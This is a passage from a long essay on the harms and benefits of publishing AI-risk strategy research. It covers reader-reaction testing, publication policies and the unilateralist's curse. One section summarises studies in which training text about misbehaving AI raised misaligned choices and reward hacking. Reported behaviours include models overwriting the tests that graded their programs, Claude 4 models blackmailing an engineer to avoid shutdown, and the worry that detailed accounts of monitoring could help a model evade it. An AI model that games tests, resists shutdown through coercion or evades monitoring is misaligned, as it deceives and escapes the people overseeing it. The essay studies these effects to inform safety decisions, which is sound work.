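The claim that a forecast helped prevent what it predicted needs the same kind of evidence. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, the authors could say that their warning helped, while critics could say that the danger was never there. To support the authors' claim, someone would have to identify a company or government that slowed down and show that the scenario contributed to its decision, because ordinary technical delays could also have made the forecast wrong.

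### Estimating reactions before publication

An author can test a draft much as Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines. The author randomly assigns people to read the draft, a plainer version or something unrelated, then asks everyone about the risk, a few policies and some other harms. The author could also ask those who read either version how likely they think the author considers the main event, and by when. If half of them answer "certain" and "2027" and the author believes neither, the text is misleading in a way that is easy to fix. Asking the same people again a month later would show how much of the effect remains.

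If such a test has 1,000 people in each group and support for a policy is near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 4 percentage points. The test could not reliably detect a real effect of 1 point, although an effect of that size could matter in a close vote.

Test readers can find problems that a survey would miss. Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027*, far more than most publications get, including congressional staffers, people at Washington think tanks and well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus. More than 100 of them commented on the draft in December 2024. Yet many readers took the scenario as a prediction of certain doom or a case against China. Reviewers who are asked whether a story is plausible may not mention how someone with other loyalties would read it. A few Chinese readers, or a few officials who cared mainly about national security, could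 have been asked to summarise it in their own words.

The authors also offered $100 for each error found, at least $250 to anyone who persuaded them to change their minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Kokotajlo hoped that a collection of different scenarios would weaken the impression of certainty, but a contest drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. Sun suggested keeping an updated list on the website of new evidence that had changed the authors' views. That seems like a good idea, because most people who saw the original won't see a correction on a separate blog. Before publishing, an author can decide where to post a revised date and what would prompt the revision.

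None of these methods predicts rare reactions well. Suppose one reader in 100,000 would respond to a work by doing something drastic, such as starting a reckless AI project. A test with 1,000 readers would have a 99% chance of including no such person, but an audience of a million would include about ten. If none of the 1,000 readers reacted badly, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate would still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a million.

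A random sample is also unlikely to include the readers who matter most, such as a vice president. Because people also react to each other, a scenario that leaves individual readers calm may have a different effect once newspapers have covered it and a rival government has complained. For these cases, an author would do better to list the few dozen people whose reactions could matter most, ask people who know them how those readers would interpret the draft, and assign probabilities to the worst plausible responses. Those probabilities will be rough, but a survey that found no change would not justify setting them to zero.

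## Effects on AI systems trained on the text

A forecast can help bring about what it describes by influencing the people who read it, and it might also do so by influencing AI systems trained on it. Developers train language models on huge collections of public text, which include novels about murderous computers, news stories about chatbots and research on how an AI might deceive the people overseeing it. A model trained on these texts may behave like the AI systems they describe.

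### How a description could become a tendency

Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Midtraining continues this training on a smaller, selected body of text. Post-training then uses example conversations and rewards for good answers to turn the model into a useful assistant.

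If a prompt opens with "You are an AI assistant", a pretrained model predicts what an AI assistant would do next. What it learned about AI systems in training can affect that prediction, even if nothing in the prompt refers to it. For instance, training on thousands of articles claiming that AI systems resist shutdown could make a model more likely to resist it when playing the assistant.

In March 2025, Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He argued that training a powerful model on posts warning that such models will probably turn out badly makes it more likely to become misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. He also thought that training data could make a model better at getting around security and monitoring. He proposed measuring the effect in existing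 models and comparing remedies on a small scale before asking a large company to adopt one. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he called self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical".

Turner's two concerns need separate estimates. A model's inclination to misbehave probably depends on how often its training text describes misbehaviour. Its ability to evade a monitor could come from a single clear explanation of how the monitor works, and that explanation would then be an information hazard whose recipient is an AI.

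### Experiments that changed the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the first concern by training four models that differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The researchers trained one model on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, they filtered out most of the text about AI and replaced it with other text. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus about 1% of AI-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

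The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In a question inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, which was drawn mainly from articles and blog posts. The researchers wrote no documents for the questions drawn from a textbook.

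| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AI had an effect only in situations close to the ones they described. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to situations they did not cover.

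The filtered model's results suggest that existing writing about AI does affect models. However, the filter removed neutral and favourable text along with the warnings, so the warnings may account for only part of the 14-point difference on the article questions. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. A single run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips, which is why they did not repeat the training.

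An earlier study at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), examined reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Pretrained models were given one of two sets of invented documents about Anthropic's Claude models. One set, of 150 million tokens, claimed that Claude often hacks rewards, and the other, of 92 million tokens, claimed that it never does. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking.

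In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. A smaller model, Haiku, showed a similar pattern, but another model in the series showed no increase after the first set. These documents repeatedly made a direct claim about the model's own character. A typical strategy paper says some future AI might behave badly, so its effect per page is probably smaller.

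### What survived later training

The public uses models that have been through post-training, so an effect that disappears at that stage matters much less. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI.

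After post-training, the model trained with added documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When the researchers added the bad documents only near the end of the earlier training, some of the harm lasted. A forum post on the same study, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that further training on harmless material partly undid the post-training, moving the models back towards their earlier rates of misalignment.

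Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed the worst effects. For example, Haiku models that had learned from the first set of documents sometimes tried to overwrite the tests that graded their programs, but never or almost never did so after post-training. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some too small to distinguish from chance. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for reward hacking after post-training had made it rare. The models that had read that Claude hacks rewards then showed more reward-seeking than the others, so post-training may have hidden a tendency without removing it.

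The main contrary result is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. OpenAI used the documents from Tice and colleagues, but with a model about the size of its o4-mini, which is much closer to a commercial product than their models. One version was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but no safety training.

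On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions still differed in the expected order, though by less than before. On most tests using realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents about AI scored about the same, and at least as well as the version trained without them. On tests where the model carried out tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggested that both sets of documents might help simply by drawing attention to alignment, so that a model learns good behaviour faster later.

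Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. In 2025 the company reported that Claude 4 models, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the safety training had mostly covered conversations and had not prepared the models to act on their own with software tools. They think that in such situations the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters, probably from science fiction. One sign of this was that a model misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

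Training on fictional stories about admirable AI characters reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through later training with rewards. These results show that adding good text can help, but they are only indirect evidence that bad text caused the problem.

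The results are compatible if post-training overrides the effects of earlier training only in the situations it covers. Developers cannot cover every situation, and the most dangerous ones are among the hardest to reproduce in training. A small effect may therefore remain in the situations where it could do the most damage, but none of these experiments shows that warnings about AI cause such an effect.

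### One publication and a whole field

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that anything the group's members write is "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and that post-training removes most of any effect it has. The group published *AI 2027* and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the numbers mostly support it.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, 5.5 billion tokens of documents about badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices on the article questions by 6 percentage points. That is as much text as 55,000 reports of 100,000 tokens, each about the length of a short book. If every report contributed equally, one would add about 0.0001 points on the article questions, and the estimate for the textbook questions would be zero. The estimate from the filter is similar. It removed about 50 billion tokens, and misaligned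 choices on the article questions fell by 14 points, or about 0.00003 points per 100,000 tokens.

A famous report would have more effect because people would copy it, review it and argue about it. If the resulting text came to a thousand times the length of the original, the first estimate would rise to about 0.1 points. Leading developers also use much larger training sets. If the effect depends on a text's share of the training set, a set of 11 trillion tokens would reduce the famous report's effect to a twentieth, or 0.005 points. If it depends on the absolute amount of text, the effect would stay at 0.1 points. Tice and colleagues leave open whether share or amount matters.

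All these figures apply before post-training, and they count answers to test questions. Nobody knows how to convert them into a probability of catastrophe. For most authors, though, the effect on models looks so small that the decision to publish should depend on the effects on human readers.

The calculation assumes that every token has the same influence, which is probably wrong. Hu and colleagues found that most of the change in reward hacking came within the first 59 million of up to 450 million training tokens. If early text matters most, one more essay on a familiar danger adds even less than estimated, while the first account of a new one could add more. This fits the advice in *Consider keeping your threat models private*, an Effective Altruism Forum post prompted by Anthropic's study, to limit public discussion of AI threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic,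 and to share the rest openly.

The effect of the field as a whole could be large enough to matter. If writing about AI risk made up a tenth of the text that the filter removed, its proportional share of the 14-point difference would be 1.4 points. A developer should care about that, but it gives a typical author little reason to keep quiet, because the benefits of the field's work add up in the same way as the harms. If harm is proportional to the amount of text, the average author should stay silent only when the average work does more harm than good.

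If the effect levels off as text accumulates, one author's decision not to publish makes no difference. The field could reduce the effect only by withdrawing nearly everything it has published, which is impossible once other people have copies. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* likewise doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of other tokens. Developers can do much more because they choose the training data.

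### Filtering, markers and better examples

Tice and colleagues used a crude filter that searched for listed terms and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. A more selective filter would keep more useful material but might miss text that influences the model indirectly. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, a model can infer a whole character from clues that each look harmless.

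Filtering also has a downside for safety. A model trained without text about deceptive AI would be of little help to a researcher designing a test for deception, or to an official asking whether a proposed law would catch it. The model itself may also be less safe. Many of the most effective documents in the experiment showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, and a model cannot learn to do this from text that never mentions such actions.

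The case for filtering is stronger for detailed accounts of how developers monitor their models, because these could help a model work out when it is not being monitored. But safety researchers may want an AI's help with monitoring. A developer could train a separate model on the full literature and let only those researchers use it, though the developer would then have two models to build and guard.

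Authors can ask developers to leave a text out of training data. They can add an instruction to a website telling automated collectors to stay away, or include a canary string in a document, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove the document. Another commenter under Turner's post thought that people who discuss misaligned AI online have a responsibility to keep their writing out of training data as far as possible, but admitted that no method is foolproof.

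An author usually cannot check whether a developer has excluded marked text from training, and a newspaper's summary of the work will not include the marker. A model that can search the web may also find the original during use. Markers have little downside if people and search engines can still read the text, so they are worth adding to a detailed account of a monitoring method, but they are a weak reason to publish something that would otherwise be too dangerous.

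In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of marker, which developers would add themselves. They taught a model with 120 billion parameters that harmful behaviour belongs only in a context labelled with an invented token, then trained it to give dangerous advice under that label. Without the label, it misbehaved in 17% of cases on a range of broader tests, compared with 41% for a model that had skipped the first stage of training. But the method did not work reliably on a smaller and a larger model, and prompts resembling the labelled ones could restore the bad behaviour. It also did no better than simply telling the model, during training, that its task was to give harmful advice.

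Adding text about well-behaved AI has the best experimental support, and it lets developers keep the safety literature in the training data. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, it lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points on average. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked almost as well as including them throughout, so a developer would not have to retrain a model from scratch. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also reduced misbehaviour substantially by training on documents that discuss the principles a model should follow.

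The most recent test is less encouraging. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a fair set of rules or by the lowest price. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents that included descriptions of AI dispatchers following the rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which the rules and the price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples were changed to favour the cheaper crew over the rules, the model followed the rules only 13% of the time.

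Both versions of the model still endorsed the rules in conversation, so asking a chatbot about its values is a poor way to learn how its training text has affected it. Baines and colleagues mostly ran each experiment once, in simple invented settings, and they expect leading developers to have better methods. If their result holds more widely, a few mistaken examples in post-training could undo the effect of much favourable text. Developers may be able to override harmful impressions from published warnings just as easily, if they know which situations to train for.

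## What others would publish, and who should decide

One report is a tiny share of the text that trains an AI model, but it can be enough to give human readers an idea. To count only the effects that would not have happened anyway, its author has to estimate what others would have published without it. If someone else would have published the same idea a year later, the report only makes the idea's good and bad effects happen a year earlier.

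### Bringing an idea forward

Suppose an idea, once public, brings 3 units of benefit a year because funders spend their money better. Each year there is also a 1% chance that someone misuses it and does 200 units of harm, an expected loss of 2 units. The idea's expected value is then 1 unit a year. An author who publishes it a year before someone else would have adds 1 unit, even if people go on using the idea for decades.

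Usually nobody knows when someone else would publish the same idea. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone would in one year, a 30% chance that it would take three years, and a 20% chance that nobody would during the ten years in which the idea matters. Publishing now therefore brings the idea forward by an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.4 years. More than half of that comes from the 20% chance that nobody else would publish. An author who says that an idea "would have come out soon anyway" is probably thinking of the most likely date and forgetting that possibility.

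A year also matters more at some times than at others. A warning about a weak safety test is much more useful in the year before legislators write the test into law than in the year after. An idea that only the owner of a very powerful AI system could misuse does little harm while nobody has such a system. The author should therefore estimate the benefit and the harm separately for the years in which the idea would otherwise have stayed private. The version someone else would publish later may also be worse, for example because it leaves out the countermeasures.

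*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this kind of judgement. In 1939, he realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Other people had the same knowledge, but that did not determine what they would do with it.

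### A rule for the whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe want authors to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than estimate what other researchers will publish.

For example, ten research groups have the same harmful idea, and the first publication will do 60 units of harm. Each group is 99% sure that one of the others will publish, so it counts only 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 units of harm as its own. If publishing gives a group 1 unit of credit, all ten publish. Each group's estimate is accurate, yet together they end up at least 50 units worse off than if they had all kept quiet.

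The individual estimate is correct by definition for a single decision that influences nobody else's. It is also the better guide when the other likely publisher would ignore any rule the field adopted. If a newspaper already has the story, a researcher who stays silent on principle prevents none of the harm and gives up the benefits of a careful version. The field-wide question is more useful when the other likely publishers are colleagues making the same calculation, because their predictions about one another come true only because they all act on them, and one group's restraint may persuade the rest.

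An author can split the probability that someone else will publish the idea by who would publish it. If there is a 30% chance that a newspaper will publish it this year and a 60% chance that a colleague will, the 30% belongs in the estimate, but the 60% belongs there only if the author has tried and failed to reach an agreement with the colleague.

Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging the line of research a paper belongs to, because later work may remove whatever made the paper harmless. Critics of OpenAI's caution over its language model GPT-2 said the model's text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda, but other researchers soon began to fix that problem. Similarly, a strategy paper that names a weakness in a law without saying how to exploit it may lead someone else to work out how.

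### The most optimistic author decides

If a field has no common rule, an idea becomes public as soon as one person who has it thinks publishing is worthwhile. Bostrom and his coauthors call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the group will act too often, because the person who most overestimates the value of acting decides for everyone.

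In their model, a publication has a true value *V*, and each of *N* authors sees *V* plus a random error. Each publishes if their estimate is above zero. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*. When *V* is negative, the chances of a mistaken publication are:

- by one given author: 1 − *F*(−*V*)
- by at least one of *N* independent authors: 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An author publishes by mistake if their error is greater than +1. *F*(1) is about 0.84, so each author has about a 16% chance of doing this. The chance that all five authors hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 58%. With ten authors, that chance rises to 82%.

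Nobody in this model is selfish, and the authors are no more likely to overestimate than to underestimate. The average of their estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether the paper is published. This does little harm when the paper is good, because if *V* is +1, at least one of the five will almost certainly publish.

Strategy research is probably more exposed to the curse than most laboratory science, because anyone who thinks of a strategic idea can post it the same day. Publishing the details of a dangerous virus requires someone to have made or studied it first.

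The formula assumes that the authors' errors are independent. But people who work on AI risk read the same books and talk to the same colleagues, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all five authors made the same error every time, the chance that at least one publishes by mistake would fall to 16%, the same as for a single author. If each error is instead the sum of a shared part and a personal part, both normally distributed, the chance is 41% when the authors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 26% when the correlation is 0.9.

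### Remedies, and what they cost good papers

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They also suggest several ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is for the authors to share their evidence and reasoning. This is sometimes impossible, because they may not know who else has had the idea, and telling one another may itself be the disclosure in dispute. They may also still disagree after talking.

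Authors can also correct for the curse on their own, by assuming that their estimate is the highest and publishing only if it exceeds a threshold above zero. If the true values of papers are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two authors and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, at least one of four authors would publish a paper worth −1 only 9% of the time, compared with 50% with a threshold of zero. At least one would still publish a paper worth +1 94% of the time.

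Finally, authors can keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. They can follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would help, because only one person's error would then matter. In the five-author case with independent errors, their model gives these results:

| Who must approve | Chance that a paper worth −1 appears | Chance that a paper worth +1 appears |
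|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| One person chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| At least three of the five | 3% | 97% |
| At least four of the five | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does very well here, but it depends on independence much more than the table shows. With a correlation of 0.5, a majority approves the bad paper 11% of the time, and with a correlation of 0.9 this rises to 15%, which is hardly better than asking one person. An author who has already consulted four like-minded colleagues will therefore learn more from one informed outsider than from a fifth.

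*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, looks more closely at authors who each correct for the curse on their own. An author's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, so the author should consider what the others' silence would imply about the paper. Suppose there are five authors, and each one's first impression of a paper is right 75% of the time. If the other four are silent because they all had bad impressions, there is less than a 4% chance that the paper is good, whatever the fifth author thinks. But if all the authors reason this way and stay silent whatever their impressions, their silence is not evidence about the paper, and each author should go back to trusting their own impression.

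The post proposes that authors with a good impression of a paper publish it only some of the time, or about 15% of the time if there are 15 authors in total. Its formulas imply that a bad paper would then appear about 43% of the time. That is far better than the 99% expected if everyone followed their first impression, but a majority vote among the 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Asking the others seems much more sensible than publishing at random.

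Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. Counting only people who could publish the idea excludes anyone who judged a line of work harmful and gave it up, which biases the vote towards publication. A vote among insiders can be biased against publication. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, and most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Similarly, a panel drawn from AI companies is a poor judge of whether to publish a strategy paper that warns about those companies' leaders.

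The history of science raises a broader difficulty. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) found it embarrassing that their principle seems to tell Galileo to stop defending the idea that the Earth moves round the Sun. They replied that people in the past may have been much too deferential, so the curse happened to push them in the right direction, and that humanity might also simply have been lucky. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the historical record as a reason to reject the principle. The reply about deference suggests a more limited conclusion, that the right amount of caution depends on how timid the field already is.

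### When one person can block

The curse also works in reverse when every member of a group has a veto, because the most pessimistic member then decides. In the last row of the table, a paper worth +1 would be blocked 58% of the time, exactly as often as a paper worth −1 is published when anyone can publish. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

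*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes something close to a universal veto, under which researchers would not spread information that a colleague considers dangerous to release, even if they think the colleague is wrong. It argues that without such a rule, either the truly dangerous information will leak along with the rest, or people will stop talking to anyone outside their own circle.

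The rule makes sense for something a colleague has revealed in confidence, because otherwise the colleague would have said nothing. Applied to everything an author might publish, it would give the final decision to the most worried person in the field. A few reviewers who have heard the objection and can overrule it would settle such disagreements better.

### Policies written for technical work

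The best-known publication policies in AI concern models and technical results. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the weights (the numbers a model learns) of its larger versions because it feared that people would use them to produce fake reviews, comments and news in bulk. It then released the model in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version to show that anyone with bad intentions could do the same. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that a delay of several months was too long, because people who find software flaws often wait only about a month to publish them. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could learn to detect it. The team published the code, but for several months it gave the weights of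 the larger version only to researchers who asked by email.

Staged release works poorly for strategy research. OpenAI could release a small language model and watch how people used it before releasing larger, more capable ones. An idea seldom has a smaller version to test first, and a reader who understands it can repeat it without model weights. But others could still play the students' role, because one organisation's restraint lasts only until someone else with the same ability decides to publish.

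MIRI went further in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), announcing that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous AI research.

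MIRI's researchers were trying to understand how to build an AI whose goals could be trusted, and MIRI could not predict whether their insights would also help people build more powerful AI. An insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't speed up computers, or probability theory, which became central to machine learning. MIRI also found that researchers at closed retreats reported thinking more freely, because they no longer had to judge whether an idea was safe to share while they were still forming it.

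That last reason applies to strategy research as well. People are more likely to think through an alarming plan if they know that what they say will stay private. MIRI's argument that early results are of little use to others applies less to strategy research, since an official drafting a law may find half-finished thoughts about it very useful. MIRI kept its technical work private while publishing a long account of its strategy.

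*Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), from the AI alignment start-up Conjecture, is more detailed. It sorts projects into secret (only named individuals may know about them), private (only selected groups may know) and public. Each secret or private project has a list of the people who know about it. An appointed coordinator has access to everything and helps decide how to classify new projects. Anyone, including senior managers, who leaks on purpose loses their job.

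The policy covers only information that would help people build artificial general intelligence sooner, and it explicitly excludes risks to Conjecture's reputation. Strategy research needs the same exclusion, because an organisation can easily mistake embarrassment for danger. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. In the model above, with independent errors, all the members would agree to publish a paper worth +1 42% of the time in a project of five people and 18% of the time in a project of ten. A rule that strict may suit a method for making AI more powerful, but it would stop a great deal of useful strategy work.

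Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and campaign groups, has made six recommendations for publishing machine-learning research responsibly, addressed to individual researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. Conferences and journals have much less power over strategy research, because most of it appears on websites and forums where no editor can refuse it. The responsibility therefore falls on authors, their employers and their funders. The coalition also suggested an idea that would suit them well, a pool of advisers bound by confidentiality agreements whom researchers could consult before a difficult decision. The pool would include security experts, social scientists and science-fiction writers.

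Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, come closest to covering strategy research. They want AI companies to set up review boards with at least one member each from the technical safety, governance and security teams. The boards would review the most important decisions about sharing information from any type of project, and they mention strategy documents as one type. A deadline of about two weeks would prevent a board from blocking a paper by not reading it. Wasil and colleagues warn that reviewers might fear retaliation if they advised against something their managers wanted to publish, though reviewers from outside the company would have less to fear.

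### Restricted release of a strategy paper

Strategy researchers most often restrict release by circulating a private draft. *AI 2027*, a recent example, received comments from more than 100 people as a draft. That gave many chances to correct mistakes, but a draft with that many readers is no longer a secret. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, there is a 74% chance that all of them will. If each has a 95% chance, the figure is 21%. For 100 people who each have a 99% chance, it is 37%.

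An author who expects to publish a paper can therefore improve it by showing it to many readers. But this is a poor way to find out whether a paper is too dangerous to publish, so an author who is unsure could start by showing a summary to two or three people.

Delay gives the author time to learn more before publishing, which cannot be undone. Suppose a paper is equally likely to be worth 4 units or −2, so publishing it now is worth 1 unit on average. In a year the author will know which value is right, but the delay will have reduced the 4 units to 3. Waiting, and then publishing only if the value is positive, is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units on average, so the author should wait. If the delay would instead reduce the 4 units to 1.5, waiting would be worth only 0.75, and the author should publish now.

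The calculation also changes if the author will learn nothing by waiting. A delay needs a purpose, such as giving a regulator time to change a rule. Partnership on AI distinguishes several kinds of delay, including waiting until defences are ready, announcing a date in advance, and waiting for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing. If the author announces a date, it is harder to postpone the paper indefinitely, but everyone will also know there is something to look for.

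Wasil and colleagues developed the last kind into a scheme called responsive release. Researchers store a finding privately with a reliable record of the date, and publish it once another team has published something similar or a set time has passed. The record lets them claim credit for being first. Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century, when he announced his law of springs as an anagram. For strategy research, the scheme would reduce the pressure to publish before a colleague does. But it suits hazardous findings better than warnings, because a warning is little use if it appears only after someone else has given it.

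Publishing conclusions without the details works when the danger lies in the details. For example, researchers can publish the finding that a certain kind of audit is easy to cheat and describe the method only to the auditors. This approach fails for an idea hazard, where the conclusion itself is dangerous. Authors can also misjudge which parts are safe. Partnership on AI imagines a student who reconstructs a system from the parts its makers thought were harmless.

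Briefing officials privately works only if the author can find the right ones. For example, Partnership on AI notes that nobody is in charge of people's tendency to believe fake videos, and looking for the right person may mean describing the problem to many wrong ones. Officials may also do nothing, and nobody else will know enough to press them to act. An author who briefs an agency could therefore tell it at the start when the paper will appear.

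### What secrecy costs

MIRI expected that under its own policy it would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get less feedback from people elsewhere, and help other researchers less. Donors would have less evidence that its work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take effort. MIRI thought these drawbacks would be substantial and that it would bear most of them in full, but it still expected to make faster progress overall. This forecast came from the organisation that had chosen the policy, and outsiders would have found it hard to check.

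Losing outside criticism probably does more harm to strategy research than to MIRI's mathematics. A mathematician can check a proof alone, but checking a claim about how a foreign government will react to a treaty takes people who know that government, and few of them are likely to belong to a small private circle. Members of the circle may therefore agree on a mistaken claim for years.

Secrecy also makes it hard to compare risks. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this problem in work on biological risks. Deciding whether biological weapons or AI deserve more money requires asking how likely each is to cause extinction, and even thinking through the answer for biology can create an information hazard. Newcomers therefore defer to senior people whose reasons they cannot examine. If AI strategy researchers treat their main arguments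 as hazards, they will have the same difficulty and will be less able to notice when senior people are mistaken.

Conjecture warned its employees that keeping their work secret could be emotionally hard on them, and that someone who felt stressed or isolated was more likely to leak. Two staff members volunteered as confidants. People may also be dishonest about their reasons for secrecy. Partnership on AI worries that a company might claim to be acting responsibly when it is really protecting its intellectual property, and a research group could use the same excuse to hide weak work.

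Attempts at secrecy can also make things worse. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression draws attention, and the case of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, fits that warning. In the late 1970s, the magazine worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, which only four governments were thought to know. Its staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by keeping the public out of the debate. The US Department of Energy sued to stop the article, but its case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had already printed some of the supposed secrets. The magazine published the article, and many people took the lawsuit as a sign that the article was at least partly right.

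Someone writing a strategy paper can avoid most of this by deciding what to withhold before anyone outside a small group has seen it. Once the paper is public, a reader who thinks it dangerous will usually do better to write to the author privately than to demand its removal publicly, because a public demand draws attention to the dangerous material and makes people more likely to copy it.

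## Widely read works that have been judged beneficial

People who think that publishing strategy research does good usually point to particular works, as Rozendal did in 2019. Checking such a claim requires finding out who read the work, what they did afterward, what they would have done without it, and what harm critics attribute to it. It also matters who called the work a success, because that person may have written it, paid for it or employed its author.

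Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the best-documented case in AI risk. Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. He also argues that one AI project might get far enough ahead of the others to impose its goals on the world. He then considers how to control such a machine and what society should do in the meantime.

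### Oxford's claims for the book

British universities receive some of their public funding based on case studies showing that their research changed something outside academia. The University of Oxford's *AI* is one such case study. Oxford employed Bostrom, chose the evidence and stood to gain from a good mark. The standard form has headings for the research, its impact and the supporting sources, but none for harm or for what would have happened anyway.

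According to the university, the book sold more than 250,000 copies, appeared in 31 languages and reached over 7 million people online. The last figure seems to come from a single talk by Bostrom, which had 4.8 million views on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some people will have watched the talk twice, and many will not have read any of the book.

Oxford also collected dozens of public comments from people who said the book had changed their view of AI. One person wrote that the book made them want to change fields and work on how to control AI, but Oxford does not report whether they did.

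A few readers later became influential. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, finished the book and posted *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* for friends. In 2023, the British government chose him to lead its new taskforce on advanced AI. His notes show that he took the subject seriously years before he had any power over it, but we can't tell from them how much of that was due to Bostrom.

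Oxford's evidence that Bostrom and his colleagues changed policy consists largely of recommendations from Parliament:

- In March 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee. It went on to recommend a standing commission on AI.
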